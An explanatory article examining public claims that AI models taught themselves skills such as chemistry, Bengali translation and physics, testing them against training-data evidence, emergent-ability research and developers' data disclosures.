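# Claims that AI systems teach themselves unexpected skills, and how to check them against training data

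## How models acquire skills, and what "taught itself" can mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, and in the process it acquires abilities such as translating, writing code or answering chemistry questions. Because nobody programs these abilities by hand, developers, journalists and politicians sometimes claim that a model taught itself a skill, or that it has a skill nobody trained it to have. Such a claim can mean several things, only some of which can be checked against training data.

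In March 2023 Chris Murphy, a US senator from Connecticut, claimed that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". In the tweet, which Gizmodo (2023) printed in full, he wrote that chemistry "wasn't built into the model", that nobody had programmed it to learn the subject, and that it had "decided to teach itself". In 2026 the Harvard Gazette, Harvard University's news outlet, published *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, about a result in theoretical physics that four physicists had reached with OpenAI's models. The reporter wrote that OpenAI had prioritized coding in ChatGPT but "hadn't taught it to work on complex physics problems", and that ChatGPT "simply learned while absorbing oceans of information". The article doesn't attribute these statements to anyone at OpenAI.

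Murphy's tweet drew immediate criticism. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that every sentence in it was incorrect. Her reasons, given in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (Mitchell, 2023), were that no agent inside the chatbot decides anything and that the training data included a lot of text about chemistry. VentureBeat reported that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI policy, accused Murphy of fear-mongering. The linguist Emily Bender told Gizmodo that ChatGPT answers the public's questions because OpenAI gave it an interface for doing so. Murphy replied that he knew AI does not learn as a human does and that he had been "using shorthand".

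The shorthand was probably not his own. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom* traced the tweet, through an unnamed source, to a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry. In *The Ai Dilemma*, an unofficial transcript of a 2023 talk, Harris and Raskin compare language models to the golem of Jewish folklore, with "emergent capacities that you didn't bake into the inanimate clay".

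Some of the corrections went too far the other way. Twitter users attached a note to the tweet, and Vice reported that the note called ChatGPT "a system of averages". The Daily Beast said the chatbot cannot teach itself anything because it is a predictive text program like the one on a phone. The physics result of 2026 would be hard to explain if these descriptions were complete. Mitchell's objection to "every sentence" also covers the statement that nobody programmed ChatGPT to learn complicated chemistry, which is true, at least in its plainest meaning, but not very informative.

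### Where a skill can come from

Models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. For example, a school textbook might contain the sentence "Sodium reacts with water to give hydrogen and sodium hydroxide." A model that has learned only English grammar will divide its probability for the last word among hundreds of nouns. If its parameters also encode some chemistry, it will put most of the probability on "hydroxide" and predict better.

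The usual measure of error, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so it falls as prediction improves. Training reinforces anything that lowers the loss, including knowledge of spelling, French verbs, programming syntax or the behaviour of alkali metals. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) lists syntax, computer code, writing in any style and factual recall among the abilities that, to many people's surprise, came out of next-token prediction. The model produced by this training is called the base model.

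Post-training covers all training after pretraining. Developers may train the model to imitate example answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the training adjusts it towards those that score well. Post-training on some tasks can improve others. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes how models trained on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions could then follow instructions for tasks outside the mixture. Post-training may also only bring out skills the model acquired in pretraining, so the stage at which a skill first appears doesn't reliably show which stage produced it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that recent studies stress that post-training often elicits such latent capabilities, and that models trained with similar amounts of computation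 therefore differ widely.

Two more sources come in only when someone uses the model. One is the prompt. In few-shot prompting, the user includes a few worked examples before the question, while zero-shot prompting includes none. Neither changes the model's parameters, but in few-shot prompting the user supplies part of the method. The other source is tools. Many systems can search the web, use a calculator or run a program, and whatever a tool returns becomes part of the answer.

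According to the Gazette's article, Alex Lupsasca, one of the four physicists, had been stuck on an equation for magnetic fields around pulsars. A model solved it in 11 minutes using a formula from an obscure Norwegian mathematical journal of the 1950s. The article doesn't specify whether the formula was in the pretraining text or the model found it with a search. These possibilities support different claims about what the model had learned.

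"Nobody programmed it" is true of nearly every skill a model has, so it can't show that any one of them is unusual. Engineers did program the arithmetic in a pocket calculator, but nobody programmed English grammar, the capital of France or chemistry into ChatGPT. In a discussion of *Claude 4*, a later chatbot, Scientific American's *Claude 4 Chatbot Raises Questions about AI Consciousness* uses the image of a garden, in which people lay out the beds and pick the seeds but do not control the growth. The image works well enough if one remembers that a gardener surprised by a plant should first check which seeds were sown, just as someone surprised by a model's skill should first check its training data.

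### Five readings of "not trained to do it"

"Not trained to do it" is a stronger statement than "nobody programmed it", because it can be false. It has at least five meanings:

1. *No relevant material.* Nothing in any stage of training carried the facts or methods that the skill needs.
2. *No examples of the task.* Relevant material may have been present, but no instance of the task itself together with its solution.
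3. *No examples included on purpose.* Examples may have been present, but only as incidental data, which is material that entered the training set without anyone choosing it for that purpose.
4. *No training stage aimed at the skill.* Nobody ran a stage of training, such as reinforcement learning on problems of that kind, in order to improve it.
5. *No one predicted it.* Before anyone tested the model, nobody had forecast that it would have the skill.

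Murphy's remark that chemistry "wasn't built into the model" comes closest to claiming that the training data contained no relevant material. Mitchell replied, in substance, that the data included chemistry text, which refutes that claim. She was inferring this, since OpenAI had not published its corpus. (Grady Booch, a software engineer who also corrected Murphy, told The Daily Beast that this secrecy was "most unethical".) The inference is safe for chemistry, because a collection of books, journals and web pages large enough to train ChatGPT almost certainly covers the subject. It would be much less safe for a language with few speakers, or for a laboratory technique that nobody has written up.

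A claim that a model saw no examples of a task can still be true if its training data contains related material. Quanta Magazine described a test, one of a set of 204, in which models had to name the film that a string of emojis stood for. One of the simplest models rambled about a man who is a man, mid-sized ones guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex answered *Finding Nemo*. Any large collection of web text will include plot summaries of *Finding Nemo* and pages that explain what each emoji depicts, but neither is an example of the task. Emoji puzzles with their answers in the training text would refute the claim, and people do post such puzzles online. If the training text included the test question with its answer, or a close variant, researchers would call that contamination, and the test score would lose much of its value.

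A claim that nobody included examples on purpose has to be checked against what the developer did and why. In April 2023, the American broadcaster CBS reported that a Google program had adapted to Bengali, a language "which it was not trained to know". This could mean that nobody included Bengali on purpose. Finding Bengali sentences in the training data would not refute that claim, but it would be refuted by a data recipe that gave Bengali extra weight, or by evidence that the developer bought Bengali text to teach the program the language.

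The Gazette's remark about physics is best read as a claim that no training stage aimed at the skill. Post-training records would refute that claim if they showed physicists writing model answers, or reinforcement learning on physics problems. The article leaves some doubt about which model the remark covers. Lupsasca published a paper on black-hole symmetries in June. In August he tested a newly released ChatGPT, which got through the calculations in under 30 minutes. The paper was public by then, so it matters whether the model could look it up. He contacted OpenAI, and the remark about untaught physics refers to that time. The Gazette calls the model ChatGPT-5.2 pro, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so either the name or the date looks wrong.

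Later events complicate the claim further. OpenAI sped up the launch of a programme to hire specialists to strengthen ChatGPT's reasoning, beginning with mathematics and theoretical physics, and Lupsasca became its first recruit in October. He invited his former teacher Andrew Strominger to pose the problem that made the news only after joining. It concerned gluons, the particles that bind the atomic nucleus. The physicists contributed a good deal. Strominger picked a question that people understood well enough to state clearly, and Alfredo Guevara had already worked out a very complicated expression that the group could not simplify. ChatGPT-5.2 pro then proposed an answer, an in-house model proved it in 12 hours, and the group spent a week breaking down the solution and checking it by hand.

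So the remark could be true of the model Lupsasca tried in August but not of the in-house model that found the proof. Even for the August model, "hadn't taught it physics" would not rule out heavy training on mathematics and code, whose methods carry over to physics.

People who correct these claims tend to refute only the strongest reading, that the training data contained no relevant material. Chemistry text in the data is enough to refute that. It does not show that the model had seen the particular kind of problem it solved, that anyone had included chemistry deliberately, that a later training stage had drilled the subject, or that anyone had expected the result. Murphy could have conceded Mitchell's point about the data and still denied all four. Proof that engineers deliberately added worked examples would refute more, including the claims that there were no examples and no relevant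 material. But critics rarely have that kind of evidence. They usually have a reason to believe that related text was somewhere in the data, which counts only against the claim that there was no relevant material.

### The claim that no one predicted it

The last reading, surprise, depends on what people expected, so it needs a different kind of evidence from the others. Researchers have also studied it the longest, under the name "emergent abilities".

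In 2022, Wei and colleagues gave the standard definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They argued that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extending the trend of the smaller models. As the computation used in training increases, performance stays close to random guessing up to some point and then climbs well above it. In a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. Question answering in Persian showed a similar pattern. A model that answers questions in Persian must have seen some Persian in training, so an ability can be emergent under this definition even when the training data contains relevant material.

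Public discussion soon blurred the distinction. In April 2023, Virtualization Review's *'Emergent Abilities'* said that models "somehow learn things they shouldn't be able to know", then quoted the abstract by Wei and colleagues as though it described the same thing. Researchers had added to the confusion. Wei and colleagues wrote that emergent tasks are also unpredictable in the sense that pretraining does not explicitly include them, which amounts to claiming that the training data contains no examples of the task. Krakauer and colleagues found that the literature used the term both for sudden jumps with scale and for any capacity a model was not explicitly trained to have.

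Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, then argued that the jumps could come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a point is *p* multiplied by itself ten times. (Tokens are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.)

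| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Between the first row and the second, accuracy per token rises by 0.30 and the score by about 0.11. Between the second and the last, accuracy rises by only 0.15, but the score rises by almost 0.5. The underlying skill improves steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this effect. With 100 questions, a model that gets each token right half the time will score exactly zero about nine times in ten, and will appear to have no ability at all.

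The same reasoning can be tried on a much-cited example, three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) repeats figures of 1 percent correct with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent with 13 billion and 80 percent with 175 billion. If each answer is treated as three independent digits, which is a simplification, the accuracies per digit are about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The second increase in size is also much larger than the first, roughly thirteenfold against twofold. Per doubling in size, accuracy on single digits rose by about 0.19 in the first step and 0.13 in the second, so there was no sudden improvement on this measure.

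Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring, from all-or-nothing to a count of wrong tokens, and the sharp rise became a smooth one. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under all-or-nothing scoring. In BIG-Bench, the large public collection of tests from which many of the claims came, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, announced the result under the heading that general AI "Will Be Foreseeable".

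That goes beyond what the experiments showed. Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. They found that cross-entropy loss on six of the tasks improved even in small models whose scores were near random, but added that this did not let anyone predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply. A smooth curve plotted after the large model exists does not show that anyone could have predicted its score beforehand.

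Later work has weakened the scoring explanation without restoring the original picture. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a strange way to grade arithmetic, since an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. A more serious problem is that some jumps persist under gradual scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, reports that on two broad knowledge tests, both accuracy and the probability the model gave to the right answer stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then rose. Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss rather than size, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. This makes an ability more predictable in one respect, because developers can forecast loss well, but someone still has to find the threshold.

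Two findings in the survey by Berti and colleagues suggest why the two sides kept getting different results. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, identical except for their random starting point, on tasks such as counting. Near the critical size, the runs split into a group that mastered the task and a group that failed. A single run can therefore jump even though the probability of success rises smoothly with size. Sun and Wang (2025) compared several thousand public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any, as one would expect if pooling many models averages out the jumps in individual ones. Neither result fully supports Wei and colleagues or Schaeffer and colleagues, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

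According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), developers routinely use small models to predict the performance of large ones, but the predictions are not always reliable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), by contrast, treats performance on tasks as a predictable function of a few observable quantities. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that only a minority of the formulas for predicting task scores hold up when extended to larger models. They instead measured how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution, which provides a signal even when the model cannot yet solve the problem. Across 18 models and six hard reasoning tests, rankings based on this measure had a correlation of 0.81 with the true rankings, compared with 0.36 for rankings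 based on ordinary loss. In a separate experiment, the method forecast performance across an 18-fold increase in computation with about half the error of the alternatives.

Anyone checking a claim that a skill was a surprise should first find out whether anyone tried to predict it. "No one predicted it" may be true only because no one tested smaller models on that task, or because those who did used an all-or-nothing score on too few questions. The claim that no one could have predicted it is much stronger, and only results from smaller models can test it. The developer would score several of them on the same task, with partial credit and enough questions to tell 0.1 percent from zero, and write down a forecast with a margin of error before testing the large model. The skill was predictable if the large model's score falls within the margin, and a real surprise if the score lands far outside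 it, even if the training data contains many worked examples. A complete list of the training data would not help with any of this, because it doesn't show how large a model must be before it begins to add three-digit numbers correctly.

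## Google's Bengali claim, checked against Google's own data

PaLM (Pathways Language Model) is a language model with 540 billion parameters that Google announced in 2022. Google executives and CBS made striking claims about its Bengali. In May 2023 three researchers, two of them at Google, published a search of its training data that lets anyone check most of those claims. Four people made them, and they did not all claim the same thing:

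- At Google I/O, the company's developer conference in May 2022, chief executive Sundar Pichai (2022) claimed that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations. He added that nobody had explicitly taught it to translate or to answer questions.
- In April 2023 the correspondent Scott Pelley narrated a segment of CBS's *60 Minutes*. According to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, he told viewers that a Google program "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know".
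- James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, told CBS in the same segment that after a little prompting in Bengali the program "can now translate all of Bengali".
- When researchers objected, Google's spokesman Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that Google had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but had not trained it to translate or to answer questions.

CBS did not name the program on air. BuzzFeed News identified it as PaLM, and a CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the segment concerned PaLM and not Bard, the Google chatbot that later incorporated PaLM's technology. The Business Standard's *Google AI teaches itself Bangla* and Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* both wrongly named Bard and attributed Pelley's narration to Pichai. When the clip went viral again in February 2026, NDTV's *Amid Claims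 Around Sentient AI, Sundar Pichai's Comment On Models "Unexpected Capabilities"* (2026) also credited the Bengali example to Pichai, though it added that the model had trained on multilingual data. A reader who relied on these reports could look up the wrong model's training data, and would miss what Pichai himself claimed in 2022, which is more specific and harder to refute.

Pichai demonstrated his claim with a prompt that began with two worked examples, each a question in Bengali with answers in both Bengali and English. PaLM then correctly named "Amar Sonar Bangla" as the national song of Bangladesh and answered, in Bengali, a question about popular pizza toppings in New York City. Pichai called the first answer "not that surprising", because one would expect that content to exist in Bengali. So in 2022 he assumed that PaLM had trained on Bengali text. The prompt also contained a little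 parallel text, since each worked example paired a Bengali answer with its English version.

### How much Bengali was in the data

Pelley's narration was the easiest claim to check. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team (no relation to Melanie Mitchell), pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM listed Bengali among the model's training languages. BuzzFeed News put Bengali's share of the training data at 0.026 percent, which is about 200 million of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens. The Daily Beast reported roughly 194 million. The two figures agree if the percentage excludes source code, which made up 5 percent of the data.

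Fox News printed the share as .006 percent. That would be about 47 million tokens, less than a quarter of the true amount.

Even the correct percentage sounds negligible, so it helps to convert it into a number of books. If a Bengali word takes four tokens on average, 200 million tokens are 50 million words, or about 500 novels of 100,000 words each. Pelley's claim is therefore false if it means that the training data contained no Bengali, which is almost certainly how a viewer would have understood it. Mitchell also explained why the program seemed to adapt when prompted, writing that a model trained on Bengali "will quite easily slide into what it knows of Bengali".

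Her figure does not refute Pichai, though, because a model could train on 200 million tokens of Bengali and hundreds of billions of English without a single sentence appearing next to its translation. Such a model might still be able to translate. In the same speech, Pichai announced 24 new languages for Google Translate and described a method by which a model learns to translate a language without training on direct translations of it. To find out whether PaLM had learned this way, someone had to search its training data for translations.

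### Searching the data for translations

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, did this for English paired with 44 other languages. They looked for "incidental bilingualism", their term for text in two languages that ends up in a model's training data unintentionally.

Google had fed PaLM its training text in blocks of exactly 2,048 tokens, made by joining short documents and cutting up long ones. Briakou and colleagues split the blocks again wherever one document ended and another began. They called each resulting piece an instance. An instance is therefore a whole document or a fragment of one, and two sentences in the same instance really did stand together in something PaLM trained on. They then proceeded in four steps:

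1. *Label the languages.* A language-identification program, CMX, assigned a language to every token. An instance counted as bilingual if it had at least ten English tokens in a row and at least five in a row of another language. The threshold for English was higher because CMX tends to label too much text as English.
2. *Read a sample.* The researchers read 100 of the English–French instances. Five were errors, and 55 were bilingual but contained no translation, such as a web page with unrelated passages in the two languages. Another 20 contained translations, and the last 20 had a looser connection, such as an English discussion of a French quotation.
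3. *Match the sentences.* A second model, LaBSE, turned each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors in any language. For each sentence in the less frequent language, the researchers took the closest sentence in the other. They kept the pair if the cosine distance between the vectors, which is zero when they point the same way, was below 0.6.
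4. *Filter the pairs.* They threw out pairs with very short or very long sentences, pairs in which one sentence was more than twice as long as the other, and pairs that were nearly identical strings. A second language-identification program had to confirm that the two sentences were in different languages.

By this method 1.4 percent of all instances were bilingual and 0.34 percent contained at least one translated sentence. All 44 languages had thousands of translated pairs. The counts for Bengali, with French for comparison, were:

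| What the researchers counted | Bengali | French |
|---|---|---|
| Instances in that language alone | 826,933 | 109,994,921 |
| Instances mixing it with English | 64,012 | 6,743,637 |
| Instances with at least one translated sentence | 16,138 | 1,929,032 |
| Translated sentence pairs | 43,046 | 6,618,381 |

The published table has at least one misprint. It lists more than two trillion English instances, which is impossible in a dataset of 780 billion tokens. Reading the figure as two billion reproduces the overall 1.4 percent, so the misprint probably does not affect the other rows. The Bengali counts also fit Google's earlier disclosure of 194 million Bengali tokens. That works out to about 220 tokens per Bengali or mixed instance, which is plausible for a dataset that was half social media conversations.

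Briakou and colleagues admit that the programs for identifying languages, splitting sentences and matching translations all make mistakes. They expect accuracy to vary between languages and warn of unforeseen failures on web text and on languages with little data. They read a sample of the pairs only for French, and only for French did they test the pairs' quality by training a conventional translation system on them. The system scored 37.3 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how many words and short phrases match a human translation, when trained on 3.3 million mined pairs, and 38.1 when trained on the same number from a standard collection. The French pairs were therefore mostly sound, but the Bengali ones could be much worse.

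Other limitations make the count too low. The search covered only translations to and from English, and it could not detect translations shorter than a sentence.

Pichai said "never", so all 43,046 pairs would have to be false matches for him to be right. Even if 99 in 100 were, PaLM's training data would still contain about 430 Bengali sentences with their English translations. The researchers also looked for labels that introduce a translation, such as "French:", and found "Bengali:" used this way twice. Researchers commonly use the same label when they prompt a model to translate.

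So the claim is almost certainly false. Pichai may well have believed it, since a search of this kind appeared only a year later, but there was reason to doubt it. Across the 44 languages, the number of instances with translations correlated strongly with the number in the language alone (0.94), so anyone who knew that PaLM had trained on a lot of Bengali should have expected some of it to come with English translations. Pichai could accurately have said that Google never deliberately gave PaLM parallel sentences.

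### What the translations contributed

Even if PaLM trained on translations, it might have learned to translate mainly from other text. To test this, Briakou and colleagues ran ablations, retraining models with one ingredient removed. PaLM itself was far too expensive to retrain, so they built smaller versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The researchers sorted the training text into four groups. English made up 84.4 percent, other languages 14.1 percent, bilingual text without translations 1.0 percent, and text with translations 0.5 percent. They first removed the translations, then the rest of the bilingual text, and finally everything labelled as non-English, each time adding other text to keep the total the same. The table gives average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, the four languages with the most data.

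| Training data | 1 billion, zero-shot | 1 billion, five examples | 8 billion, zero-shot | 8 billion, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| English only | 1.1 | 6.1 | 17.3 | 25.9 |

In the smaller model, half a percent of the data accounted for more than half of the zero-shot score. The larger model lost only 1.8 points zero-shot and 3.0 with five examples. (In both five-example columns the last two figures are identical, as they are for every language in the detailed results. One set may be a copying error, so the zero-shot columns are a better guide to what happened with English alone.)

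The larger model's score of 17.3 with supposedly English-only data depended heavily on the language. When translating from Portuguese, the model scored 24.6 after English-only training, about the same as the 24.3 it reached with all the data. When translating from Arabic, it scored 8.5 with all the data and 0.6 after English-only training. According to Briakou and colleagues, the ability survived only for languages in Latin script. They suggest that some foreign text probably slipped past the language filter, and that languages that share a script with English resemble it in ways a larger model can exploit. Bengali has its own script, so resemblance would have helped much less.

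The ablations show little about Bengali itself. Trained on all the data and given five examples, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.3 BLEU from Bengali into English, which means it could not translate at all. The 8-billion-parameter model scored about 5.8, and about 2.8 when trained without the translations, so removing them roughly halved a very weak ability. The full PaLM scored 35.4 on the same test, but nobody has retrained a model of that size without the translations. The trend from 1 to 8 billion parameters suggests that PaLM depended on them less than the small models did, but how much less is unknown, particularly for a language with its own script and little data.

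The surviving scores also don't show that translation was learned without any translated material, because a search for whole sentences misses translated words and phrases. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this smaller material in *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model*. One example is an English article that gives a Chinese newspaper's name in both languages. In a sample of Chinese web text, they found nearly two million documents with translated words or phrases and only 2,462 with translated sentences.

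They then further trained BLOOM, an openly available multilingual model, on each kind of text. When translating from English to Chinese with three examples, the 560-million-parameter version scored 71.8 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, after training on translated words, and 69.3 after training on translated sentences. With equal amounts of randomly chosen text, it scored 67.6 and 61.8, respectively. Both kinds of translation helped, and there was far more word-level text. If Bengali web pages are similar, PaLM trained on many more translated fragments than the 43,046 pairs.

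Fu and colleagues also report a slight ability to translate in models trained on text from which they had tried to remove every trace of the other language. They attribute it to shared symbols, such as digits, and to the use of one set of parameters for both languages. So the kind of learning Pichai described may exist, but the evidence for it is weak and comes from small English-Chinese models.

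### "All of Bengali"

Manyika's claim was about how well PaLM translates, so checking it requires a different kind of evidence. The linguist Emily Bender asked on Twitter, "What does 'all of Bengali' actually mean?" and "How was this tested?" Post cited no test in the statement that BuzzFeed News printed. Briakou and colleagues did run a test, using 1,012 sentences from English Wikipedia with human translations into Bengali.

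They scored translation into Bengali with chrF, which compares the characters of the output with those of a human translation. Suppose the right word is "water" and the model writes "waiter". Taken two characters at a time, "waiter" gives *wa, ai, it, te, er* and "water" gives *wa, at, te, er*. Three of the output's five sequences occur in the right answer, so precision *P* is 0.6. Three of the right answer's four sequences occur in the output, so recall *R* is 0.75. The standard version of chrF averages precision and recall over sequences of one to six characters and combines them in a formula that gives recall more weight:

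chrF = 100 × 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

For the two-character sequences alone this gives 71, although "waiter" is simply wrong. A good translation that uses different words from the reference can score low. A chrF score of 47 therefore doesn't mean that 47 percent of the sentences are correct. It is most useful for comparing attempts at the same test, as here:

| Prompt for English to Bengali | chrF | Output in Bengali |
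|---|---|---|
| Language names in English, no examples | 27.8 | 66.5% |
| Language names in their own languages, no examples | 43.5 | 99.5% |
| Language names in English, five examples | 47.2 | 100% |

With the usual English labels and no examples, a third of PaLM's output was not in Bengali. Writing each language's name in that language raised the score by 15.7 points, about four-fifths of the gain from five worked examples. A label contains no grammar and almost no vocabulary, so PaLM must already have had most of this ability before anyone gave it an example. This is strong evidence for Mitchell's account and against Pelley's story of a program that adapted after someone prompted it.

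It also supports a modest version of what Manyika claimed. A small amount of prompting did make a large difference, and PaLM could then translate encyclopedia sentences into Bengali with some success. It was better at translating from Bengali into English, as it was with most languages. It scored 35.4 BLEU from Bengali into English and 45.9 from German, a fair comparison because the English reference sentences are the same.

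None of this amounts to "all of Bengali". The test included no conversation, dialect, poetry or legal documents, and all its sentences came from English originals. Bender rightly called the claim "unscoped" and "unsubstantiated".

### What remains of Google's defence

Post told BuzzFeed News that Google had never claimed to have kept Bengali out of PaLM's training. Pichai's speech supports this, since he expected that PaLM had been trained on Bengali text. The false statement was in CBS's narration, and Manyika may not have known how CBS would introduce his remark. But Google didn't respond when The Daily Beast asked for comment.

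Post's main argument was that Google had not trained PaLM to translate, to answer questions, or to carry information from one language to another while answering. PaLM, he said, "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". Google did not intend to teach PaLM to translate, but his claim is misleading about what the training did. When a Bengali sentence follows its English original, a model can predict the Bengali much better if it uses the English. Each such pair therefore gave PaLM a little practice in translating, whether or not anyone intended it.

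Question answering is probably similar. Nobody has published a count of the questions and answers in PaLM's data, but half of the data was social media conversations, where people often ask and answer questions. The defence is strongest for the skill that the pizza example was meant to show, answering in Bengali with facts that may appear only in English text. The search for translated sentences did not test whether PaLM's data contained examples of that skill. However, if the data included a Bengali web page about New York pizza, PaLM could have answered without any transfer between languages, and one correct answer on stage cannot rule that out.

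These are the verdicts under the five readings of "not trained to do it". Manyika's claim is missing because it was not about training.

| Reading | Knowing Bengali (Pelley) | Translating between Bengali and English (Pichai, Post) |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant material | False: about 200 million tokens | False, for the same reason |
| No examples of the task | False: ordinary Bengali text is an example | Almost certainly false: 43,046 mined pairs |
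| No examples included on purpose | Unclear: Google chose multilingual sources, but perhaps not Bengali in particular | Probably true |
| No training stage aimed at the skill | Probably true | Probably true |
| No one predicted it | No forecast to check | Doubtful |

The "probably true" verdicts for translation depend largely on statements from people at Google. Post denied any training in translation, and Briakou and colleagues, who had access to the data, describe the translations in it as unintentional. Nobody outside the company has been able to confirm this.

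Translation was also a poor example of an unexpected skill. Briakou and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 in which GPT-3 and another model, XGLM, had already translated without explicit training. By the time Google announced PaLM, it was reasonable to expect a larger model with more languages in its data to translate too. It was harder to predict how well PaLM would handle Bengali, and neither Google nor CBS mentioned any forecast.

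## Finding what a developer has disclosed about its training data

Outsiders could check the Bengali claims because Google had published a table of PaLM's training languages and two of its researchers later helped search the data. Most developers now publish much less. A training-data disclosure can be anything from one sentence to a complete dataset, and the most useful sentence may be in the appendix of a paper about something else. It helps to search in this order:

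1. Identify the exact model and version.
2. Read its technical report or system card.
3. Read the summaries that the law requires, mainly in the European Union and California.
4. Look for later papers by the same developer.
5. Look for an earlier model, or an open one, whose developer has published the data.

### The exact model

Journalists usually credit a skill to a product such as ChatGPT, but a developer can change the model behind a product without renaming the product, and the new model may have different training data. The person who gave the demonstration can often provide the model's identifier and the date of the test. The developer's documentation has further details, such as the model's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for programmers, lists the identifier of a model released in September 2026 and gives its cutoff as 30 April 2026.

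Training data can be newer than a model's knowledge cutoff, which is the date up to which the model has general knowledge of the world. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document that EU law requires, lists 6 August as the latest date of data collection. A puzzle that someone posted online in June could therefore be in the training data, even though it is newer than the cutoff.

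Models with similar names can also have different disclosures. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, collects the EU summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the group reported finding a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and could not tell whether one model was built on the other. Google had filed single documents for whole families of models, even where the training differed significantly.

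A developer may disclose nothing about the training data of a model it uses only internally. The physicists' 2026 gluon result involved two models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) covers the model that proposed the formula. The in-house model that proved the formula would need a summary only if OpenAI put it on the European market.

### Technical reports and system cards

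A technical report describes how a developer built a model and how well it performs. A system card, which large developers now publish with most major releases, deals mainly with risks and safety tests and usually includes a short passage on training data. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, Anthropic lists "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet", then public and private datasets and synthetic data, which is material that AI models generate. In the card for Claude Opus 5, the section on training data is on page 10 and takes up less than a page.

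A list of source types can't settle a claim about one skill. "Information from the internet" could include a million sentences of Breton or almost none. But if the developer lists private and synthetic data, the list does establish that failing to find examples of a task on the public web isn't enough to show that the model saw none.

Some older reports gave the percentage of training that came from each source. *LLaMA* (2023), by Touvron and colleagues at Meta, lists seven sources. About two-thirds of training used filtered web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 2.5 percent used scientific papers. The largest versions trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so about 35 billion of those came from scientific papers. A claim that such a model learned physics without any relevant material would be false.

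The LLaMA report is also informative about Bengali, although it doesn't list the language. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they filtered non-English pages out of the Common Crawl text and used Wikipedia in 20 languages, all in Latin or Cyrillic script, which rules out Bengali. If LLaMA turned out to know some Bengali, the most likely source would be text that slipped past the filter, and it would be fair to claim that Meta had not included Bengali on purpose. The report doesn't give the amount that slipped through.

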